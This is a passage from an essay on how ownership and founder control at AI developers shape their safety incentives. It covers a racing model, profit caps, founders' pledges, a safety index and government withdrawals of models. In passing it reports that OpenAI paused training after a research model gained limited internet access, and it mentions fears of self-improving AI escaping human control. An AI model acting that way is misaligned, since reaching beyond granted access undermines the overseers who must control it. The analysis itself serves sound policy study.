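But the votes that protect a founder from impatient shareholders also let the founder ignore valid objections. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, when its virtual-reality division was losing more than $10 billion a year. Investors publicly urged Zuckerberg to spend less on it. He laid off thousands of employees but kept spending on virtual reality, and nobody could overrule him.

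Agency theory is about managers who cheat shareholders. A manager who served the shareholders perfectly could still hurt everyone else.

### Who gains and who gets hurt

Suppose that releasing a model early would earn its developer $10 billion but carry a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. These figures, and the shares in the table, are invented.

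| | Share of the company | Share of the harm | Gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 40% | 0.1% | $4bn | $0.05bn |
| Universal owner | 1% | 1% | $0.1bn | $0.5bn |
| The public as a whole | 100% | 100% | $10bn | $50bn |

A universal owner is an investor, such as an index fund or pension fund, that holds shares across nearly the whole economy. Like the public, it loses five times what it gains from the release, because the disaster would damage almost everything else it owns. The founder gains 80 times what he or she risks. In general, the release is profitable for anyone whose share of the company is more than five times their share of the harm.

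So the release appeals to the founder because of where the fortune is invested, rather than its size. A billionaire with the same fortune spread across the whole economy would have a universal owner's reasons to refuse. However, universal owners can't outvote the founders of SpaceX, Meta or Anthropic, and index fund managers are investing other people's money. A fund also loses money only when its investments lose value, so it has no financial reason to consider harm to people too poor to affect share prices.

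The founder's calculation changes if the disaster would also destroy the company. A 1% chance of losing a company worth more than $1 trillion is an expected loss of more than $10 billion, so shareholders would lose more than their part of the $10 billion gain, whatever fraction they own. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so its owners would have a good selfish reason to hold back the model. The owners of a $50 billion start-up would not, because a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of only $500 million.

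But a disaster would wipe out a company only if its customers left or courts made it pay. Even a $1.5 trillion company could not cover $5 trillion of damage, and its shareholders would not owe the rest, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

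### If the founder could die too

Suppose the disaster would kill everyone. The founder can no longer leave 99.9% of the harm to other people. Accepting a 1% chance of death for $4 billion makes sense only for someone who values staying alive at less than $400 billion. Most people would give everything they own to stay alive, and an extra $4 billion hardly changes the life of someone who already has $50 billion, so even a completely selfish founder would probably refuse the gamble.

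If the risk of AI killing everyone were only 0.01%, a selfish founder might well accept it for $4 billion. American loggers face about ten times that risk of being killed at work every year, for ordinary wages. For the public, a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone who would have been born later. The founder gets 40% of the money but, of the eight billion lives at risk, considers only their own. A founder who hopes that AI will cure ageing might accept even more risk, since they would die of old age if they waited.

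Shared danger therefore discourages the wildest gambles, but not every gamble the public should refuse. Some founders think the danger is far above 1%. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, yet his company builds frontier models. He could sincerely believe this and still build them if he expected others to go ahead without him.

### Racing against rivals

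Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned that kind of reasoning into a mathematical model:

1. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ (the Greek letter mu), and each team chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
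3. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those races, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain exceeds the loss until safety falls to *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams cut safety to that level. If μ/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

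When μ and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the size of the leader's advantage matters most. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The second team can catch up only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, so winning is worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level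 falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

No developer in this model is greedy or indifferent to disaster, but even a cautious leader cuts safety to keep a rival from winning. With enough enmity, a rival's win looks as bad as a disaster. Knowing more about rivals can also increase the risk. With two teams and μ and *e* both set to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn each other's capabilities.

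Ownership affects enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. A founder with 40% of one company and no stake in its competitors has a strong financial reason to care who wins. An investor with equal stakes in every developer has almost no financial reason to care. In the model, a team with no enmity takes every precaution. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia already own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they have little formal control over either.

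The percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race that ends with the first powerful AI. They also treat precautions purely as a handicap, although customers will pay for an AI system that behaves reliably. Still, Anthropic's position resembles that of the cautious leader in the race they describe. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

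The model also doesn't support objections to private ownership in particular, because it applies equally to public teams. A government laboratory that feared a hostile country's laboratory would have the same incentives. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them where possible. When it created its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) said it would merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise, but no such merger has happened.

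### Motives other than money

Enmity can have motives other than money. In 2015, before OpenAI had any shares to sell, Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Ten years later, in a letter to staff published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that he wanted "to make sure democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI". Someone who believes that a rival's victory would mean worldwide tyranny may take risks that no amount of profit would justify. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but a sufficiently committed ideologue might have it.

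The desire for glory can have the same effect. Other shareholders take most of a company's profits, but the fame of having built the first superhuman AI would go mainly to the people in charge, and they would keep it even if they gave away all their stock.

Other motives favour caution. In the invented example, the founder who stands to gain $4 billion would refuse to release the model if they cared about other people's losses just 8% as much as their own, which doesn't take extraordinary conscience. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its listing on safety grounds, and that Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down. People who cared only about money would probably have done neither. But delaying the listing doesn't hold back any models, and people who call for a general slowdown give up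 little until a company actually slows down.

Founder control makes all these motives more important. Shareholders might dismiss a hired chief executive for giving up $10 billion for humanity's sake or for losing it out of vanity, but nobody can dismiss Musk for either. Founder control therefore makes both very good and very bad decisions more likely, and the added risk outweighs the benefit if one bad decision could be catastrophic. If five founders each had an independent 20% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 67%.

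### OpenAI's cap on returns

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. It expected to set lower limits for later investors.

Suppose an investor put in $10 million and can receive at most 100 times that, or $1 billion. A cautious plan would certainly earn the investor $1 billion, while a reckless one has a 10% chance of earning $20 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $2 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about the average would prefer it. With the cap, it is worth only $100 million on average, so the same investor would prefer the cautious plan.

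The cap doesn't change the investor's choice when the possible returns fall below it. Offered a certain $100 million or a 20% chance of $1 billion, the investor would take the gamble with or without the cap. So OpenAI's cap gave investors little reason to be careful about ordinary products. It mattered for the rare case in which one company captures a large part of the world's wealth.

The limit was already weakening before OpenAI removed it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would make it about six times as high after ten years. OpenAI had not confirmed this. In his May 2025 letter, Altman announced that everyone would have ordinary stock instead. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

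Altman's reason is only half convincing. Competition does make any one company less likely to earn enough to reach the cap, but then the cap would have cost investors very little, and yet they wanted it gone. According to Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, OpenAI said that its restructuring, including the switch to ordinary stock, would satisfy a commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. They may have wanted shares that were easier to price and sell, but they probably also wanted to keep any returns above the cap.

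The OpenAI Foundation now owns 26% of the company instead of a right to everything above the caps. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. The new arrangement gives the Foundation far more money in ordinary circumstances and less in extraordinary ones. It also lets the Foundation profit from releases. In the invented example, the Foundation would make $2.6 billion from the release that its safety committee is supposed to block.

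### The founders' pledge at Anthropic

Canelakes reports that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price. Dario Amodei has described the pledge as a response to the danger of extreme inequality, but it could also affect his decisions about safety.

A founder with Amodei's stake of about 2% would gain $200 million from the same early release. If the founder would bear 0.1% of the harm, the expected loss is $50 million, so releasing the model is profitable. With a fifth of that stake, the founder would gain only $40 million, which is less than the expected loss.

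Donating stock weakens a founder's incentive to raise the share price only if the founder doesn't care what happens to the donated stock. Someone who wants to cure malaria has just as much reason to raise the share price when the shares belong to a malaria charity, and could see a risky release that raises it as a way to save lives. Anthropic's other charitable plans add to this motive. Its Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the company, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic also adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges.

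The founders can also change their minds. The prospectus calls their pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have not decided when they will give or to whom. Fortune (2026) reported critics' claim that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires to give most of their wealth to charity, have not yet followed through.

Keeping the promise would not loosen the founders' control either. A founder can help decide how the special share votes as long as he or she keeps 2% of the stock held at the listing, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. That is about 4.8 million shares each, worth roughly $400 million at the offering price. The pledge therefore addresses Sanders's complaint about wealth but not his complaint about power. It also exposes Anthropic's investors to the problem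 Jensen and Meckling described, because people with a tiny financial stake will make decisions with other people's money.

### Outside investments

An executive with no stock in the company can still profit from its decisions. Suppose a chief executive owns 5% of a supplier, and the company gives that supplier a contract that earns it $2 billion in profit. The chief executive's share is $100 million, even if a competitor would have done the work for less.

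Altman has said he owns none of OpenAI, although news broke in September 2024 that he planned to take billions of dollars in stock, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. He also has a large personal investment portfolio. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected OpenAI's plan to list its shares to bring closer scrutiny of his investments and of the company's deals with related parties.

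The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let someone else decide. When OpenAI made a deal in 2024 with Reddit, in which Altman was a large shareholder, OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the work and its independent directors had approved the deal. OpenAI's 2019 rules went further by allowing only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to have a financial stake in the for-profit arm, and by barring those directors from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

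Such rules work well for a single contract but badly when the conflict affects nearly every decision. For example, an executive who owns shares in power companies profits when the whole industry builds more data centres, whoever supplies them, and can't stand aside from every decision about how fast to grow.

### Do AI companies drift from their missions?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually give up their social commitments. They imagine a bidder who offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so they all sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and start polluting first. Hart and Zingales suggest dual-class shares as one remedy, because a founder with most of the votes can reject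 the bid. On their account, the control that alarms Sanders can protect a company's social commitments, provided the founder shares them.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders but left themselves vulnerable to employees and suppliers of computing power, to whom they gave stock. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. On this view, OpenAI's directors lost in November 2023 because both groups opposed them at once.

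The argument fits that crisis and the removal of the profit cap well, but dependence on outside money and scarce talent may not be the main reason companies drift from their commitments. Google doesn't need outside investors, yet it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Musk firmly controlled xAI when it quietly stopped being a public benefit corporation. Competition, politics or a founder's change of mind can evidently be enough to make a company abandon a commitment.

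Staff don't always push towards profit either. Anthropic kept its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude even after President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that the company warns of lost customers in its prospectus. But it might have lost researchers if it had given in, since many at competing companies publicly supported the limits. Depending on scarce researchers can help keep a company to its mission when those researchers care about safety.

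Stock affects employees differently before and after they can sell it. Many at Anthropic can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so a fall in the price before then would hurt them. Once they have sold, they can afford to resign on principle. Fortune (2026) reported that about 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes worth more than $100 million after its listing, and people that rich don't need their salaries. However, some may leave simply because they no longer need to work, and their replacements will be given stock and have reason to worry about its price.

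*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when accidents happen, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust assessing performance. It also discusses bonds that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission, so abandoning it would cost existing shareholders money. It concedes that safety is hard to measure, that some dangers may appear long after a typical three-year award has paid out, and that few investors may want such bonds.

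Rare disasters are also hard to deter with penalties, because hardly anyone has enough to lose. If a release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the penalty has to be at least 100 times the gain to cancel out the temptation. An employee who would make $1 million from the early release would have to risk losing $100 million, and the founder who would make $4 billion would have to risk losing $400 billion.

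## Do companies with different owners behave differently?

If ownership shapes incentives, companies with different owners should behave differently. This is hard to test on AI developers because there are few of them and they differ in many other ways. Other industries offer better tests, but their companies only partly resemble AI developers.

### Nine developers and their grades

The fullest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, test results, news reports and companies' answers to a survey, up to 3 June 2026. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas:

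- how a company assesses the risks of its models
- the harm its products already do
- its written safety policies
- its plans for controlling far more powerful AI
- its governance, including protection for whistleblowers
- how much it tells the public

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4 for an A to zero for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

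| Developer | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Seven founders, with a trust that picks most directors |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | A nonprofit's board |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Alphabet's two founders |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Zuckerberg |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | D | Founders and outside investors |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | A partnership of senior managers |
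| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Musk |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | Liang |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | Not graded | Founders and outside investors |

Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one wealthy person, average 0.81, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, controlled by small groups, average 1.96. This gap fits the critics' view, but it could be due to chance. If control had nothing to do with the scores, three companies picked at random from these seven would do as badly as Meta, xAI and DeepSeek in 2 cases out of 35, or about 6%. Adding Z.ai and Mistral, which no single wealthy person is known to control, raises that to 13 out of 84, or about 15%.

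A company's home country predicts its score about as well as its form of control does. The five American companies average 1.78 and the other four average 0.64. Part of that gap may come from how the experts judged Chinese companies, which make fewer voluntary promises because they expect their government to set the rules. Among both the American and the Chinese companies, those controlled by one person score lowest. Meta and xAI score below the other three American companies, and DeepSeek scores below the other two Chinese ones. This pattern is weaker evidence because it is recent. In December 2025 DeepSeek had a D, which was higher than Alibaba's D-.

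Scores can also change a lot under the same owner. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while Zuckerberg and Musk remained in control. The experts noticed a change in Meta's attitude to AI's risks after a leadership reshuffle, so the executives an owner appoints may matter as well as the owner. For the first time, xAI didn't answer the survey, which may have lowered its score, because the institute relies on what companies disclose and finds it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one.

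The Index is also a partly circular test of whether ownership affects behavior, because one of its indicators is whether a company's legal structure protects safety from the pursuit of profit. Anthropic can earn credit just for having a trust. But this makes little difference to the ranking. Averaging the published letter grades for the five areas other than governance leaves the companies in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba tie.

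A more serious problem is that the same people chose both the ownership structure and the safety practices. Anthropic's founders worried about dangerous AI, so they set up a trust and also hired safety researchers. The company might have ranked first even with ordinary shares and an ordinary board. Its founders also received their special share only after the experts had finished grading, so that share is unlikely to explain the result.

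### Different structures, similar retreats

The leading companies have moved in the same direction, whatever their grades. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and had all reversed earlier bans on military use. Control of these companies ranges from a charity's board to a single founder, so a shared pressure such as competition explains these changes better than ownership does.

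Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, reaches a similar conclusion after comparing the structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with how the companies behave. Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation, unlike the other two, but Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when their missions conflict with their financial interests. In an earlier summary, *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque attributes this to the need to raise ever more capital and expects stock market listings to make it worse, although listings also give activist shareholders and securities regulators new ways to hold companies to their commitments.

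However, market pressure does not always decide what a company does. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than lift its limits on Claude, while OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* attributes part of the difference to legal design. It argues that OpenAI can present a controversial contract as income for its charitable parent, while Anthropic has no such parent and finds it harder to justify such a contract under its mission. This is plausible, but the convictions of Amodei or his researchers would explain the refusal equally well.

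### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy change is a good test because the company had done more than most to protect its mission from investors. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what its models could do. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protections against misuse and theft. If it couldn't put the required protections in place, it would pause.

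Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and newer models were out by the time they ended.
- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
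- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The cautious leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race reasons the same way, regardless of who its owner is.

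The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. At first it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Because Anthropic had several fast-moving competitors, that condition would not have been hard to meet.

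Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some new duties. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If it decides to go ahead with a model partly because the model would add little to existing risk, its directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust therefore has a role in some safety decisions, but Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, and review by outside experts is required only in narrow circumstances.

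Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but changed their minds. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they think it is better to admit that it wouldn't than to keep a promise it would break. They also suggest that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Their main remaining worry is that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. One of the Index's experts writes that Anthropic's retreat has already "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

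Anthropic replaced its best-known safety promise despite having a public purpose, a trust and founders with small stakes. These features may still have influenced the replacement, since Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public attack on the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also says the company used "safety branding" to attract investors and staff while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

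*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the signatories disagree about almost everything else. They include people who want to halt AI and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Oliver Hart, the economist who helped coin the term "amoral drift", also signed. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, are among the signatories with competing interests.

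Two leaders of the Future of Life Institute also signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the Index's seven experts. Their signatures are consistent with the Index, since a company can lead its industry with a C+ and still be unsafe. The statement describes Anthropic's rivals as part of the same race and singles out Anthropic for its claim to be different. But the two assessments conflict on lobbying. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic worked to weaken safety bills, while the Index says Anthropic's engagement on policy is generally positive and describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to regulation.

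### OpenAI stops training

OpenAI had also weakened its promises, yet it paused some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the break-in at Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

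These pauses are evidence that a developer under commercial pressure will sometimes stop. But they were short, and they came after security failures that OpenAI could hardly ignore. OpenAI's nonprofit control may have made them easier, or Altman may have decided that another incident would be worse than losing a few weeks. A founder with most of the votes could have made the same decision for the same reason. The pauses do show that written promises are a poor guide to conduct, since a company may do either more or less than it promised.

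### When private equity buys a nursing home

Studies of companies that are sold can separate the effect of an owner from that of culture or country, because the staff, customers and location stay much the same under the new owner. The most alarming results come from American nursing homes bought by private equity firms. These firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually try to sell them at a profit within a few years.

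Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 18,500 nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. The private equity homes attracted healthier patients, so comparing death rates directly would have been misleading. The researchers instead relied on people's tendency to choose a home close to where they live. Someone who lives near a private equity home is more likely to go there, for reasons that have little to do with their health.

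For short-stay patients whose choice depended on distance in this way, going to a private equity home raised the risk of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by about 11%. An earlier version of the study estimated about 20,000 extra deaths over twelve years. Nursing staff numbers fell after the purchases, which probably explains some of the harm.

Patients and their families can't easily judge the quality of care in these homes, just as the public can't judge whether an AI model is safe, so owners in both industries can save money on safety without losing customers. But the founders of AI companies usually plan to stay for decades, and they did not buy their companies with debt that they must repay quickly. Most American nursing homes already had private, profit-seeking owners, so the study is mainly about a change from one kind of private owner to another. The nearest equivalent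 at an AI company would be an investor who wants to sell quickly at a profit, and such investors have few votes at the leading developers.

### When Sinclair buys a television station

Owners can also change what a company tells the public. Sinclair, a large American broadcaster with conservative views, bought a group of local television stations in September 2017. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) used transcripts from 743 stations to compare the stations Sinclair bought, before and after the sale, with others in the same cities.

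After Sinclair bought the stations, the share of their airtime devoted to national politics rose by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. The coverage also moved to the right. Audiences shrank slightly, which suggests that Sinclair was not just giving viewers what they wanted. Other stations in the same cities covered the same events without these changes, so the new owner is the most likely cause.

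Sinclair's form of control resembles Meta's or SpaceX's, because the Smith family holds most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Like a large AI developer, Sinclair can reach millions of people through one central decision. But a broadcaster can send its stations a finished segment and tell them when to air it, while an AI developer can't script a chatbot's answers this way, as Musk's trouble with Grok illustrates. The study is good evidence that a controlling owner will use a medium to spread political views, but weaker evidence that the same method would work on a language model.

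### Companies that belong to foundations

OpenAI's structure has a much older equivalent in Denmark, where charitable foundations control several of the country's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar stake of 26% and also controls the choice of directors.

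*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. About 60% of them survived for at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of the others. Some of that gap probably comes from selection, because founders seldom leave a failing company to a foundation.

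Patience and low debt would be useful in an AI developer, but a company can survive for a century and still endanger other people. Replacing managers less often also has a drawback if the danger is a chief executive whom nobody will dismiss. And most companies owned by Danish foundations are not racing to build a technology that could make their competitors irrelevant.

Another Danish study is less encouraging for OpenAI. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) examined just over 100 companies and found that they performed better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management, for instance by sharing fewer members with it. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The study measured profit rather than safety, but directors too close to a company to judge its finances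 are unlikely to be better at judging the safety of its models.

### How dual-class companies age

Dual-class companies are the closest match for SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet. The favourable returns that Lichtenberg reported, from Jay Ritter's research, cover only the first three years on the market for technology companies that have listed since 1980. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, followed American companies for longer. Investors valued dual-class companies more highly than similar single-class ones when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within six to nine years.

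Bebchuk and Kastiel had predicted this sort of decline in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A brilliant founder may be the best person to run a young company, but the industry changes and the founder's skills become outdated. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, which weakens their reason to be careful. Their later paper, *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), found that most dual-class companies would let the person in control stay in control with less than 10% of the stock. Anthropic's founders would keep control with less than 3% of the company if they honoured their pledge.

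*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that as the gap between votes and ownership widens, chief executives receive higher pay and managers more often make acquisitions that lower the company's value. These decisions hurt shareholders, and a founder who overpays for a rival doesn't necessarily neglect safety. But the studies do show that founders become less careful with other people's money when they own less of the company, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more careful with other people's safety.

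### Type, number and wealth

The evidence that the type of owner matters is fairly strong. Nursing homes and television stations changed how they treated patients and viewers when a new private owner took over, and the changes seem to have depended on what that owner wanted and how long it planned to stay. This undermines the defence that market pressure forces all private owners to behave alike. Many of the nursing homes that did better were also private businesses, which is evidence against the idea that private owners are all bad.

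The number of people in control may matter too, but there is much less evidence for this. The Index gives low grades to the three developers with one person in charge, but three is a small sample, and Meta's grade improved under the same person. None of the studies from other industries compares a single controller with a group of five or ten while holding everything else equal.

There is hardly any evidence that the owners' wealth makes the difference. Page and Brin are among the richest people in the world, and Google DeepMind came third in the Index. Mistral's founders have far less money, and their company came last. Private equity funds get much of their money from pension funds, so the savings of teachers and police officers helped pay for the nursing homes where more patients died.

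A proper test of whether ownership affects behavior would need a frontier developer to change from one kind of owner to another while keeping its staff and models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but Musk controlled both companies.

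## Can governments and rival companies overrule the owners?

Even an owner whom no employee, director or investor can restrain has to obey the law and keep customers. Defenders of private development rely on both checks. Governments have police, courts and armies, which even the richest founder lacks. Customers have a reason to switch to a competitor if an owner abuses a strong position, for example by raising prices or slanting a chatbot's answers. If either check worked reliably, the last step of the critics' argument, that nothing would stop the owners in time, would be false.

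### Washington withdraws two models

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to goods and technology, and didn't need the agreement of Anthropic's founders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. An online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, so banning foreigners can mean blocking everyone. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

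OpenAI agreed to limit a release without being ordered to. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Anthropic's models were still off the market that day, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

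None of this is formally a licensing system. In an executive order that June, President Trump called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would show the government their top models up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that the government also classified the process it uses to test the models.

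Officials can stop an owner within days, but outsiders can't check what standard they apply. That makes the power easy to misuse. An official could delay the models of an owner who had annoyed the president and approve those of a generous donor, and both decisions would look like judgements about safety.

### The Pentagon meets a refusal

The government stopped Anthropic from selling a model, but it had less success earlier in the year when it tried to change the company's terms of sale. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models for surveillance and weapons.

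A government can keep a product off the market with a single order, but it needs willing engineers to adapt a model to a new military use, and many engineers sided with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still turn to OpenAI. This competition weakened an owner's power, though the owner was using that power to refuse work that many people would want a company to refuse.

A government that can overrule owners is therefore not always a safeguard. Its value depends on what the government wants.

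### "Morally binding"

In September the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump replied that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). Two weeks later, on 29 September, he invited the executives to lunch at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them.

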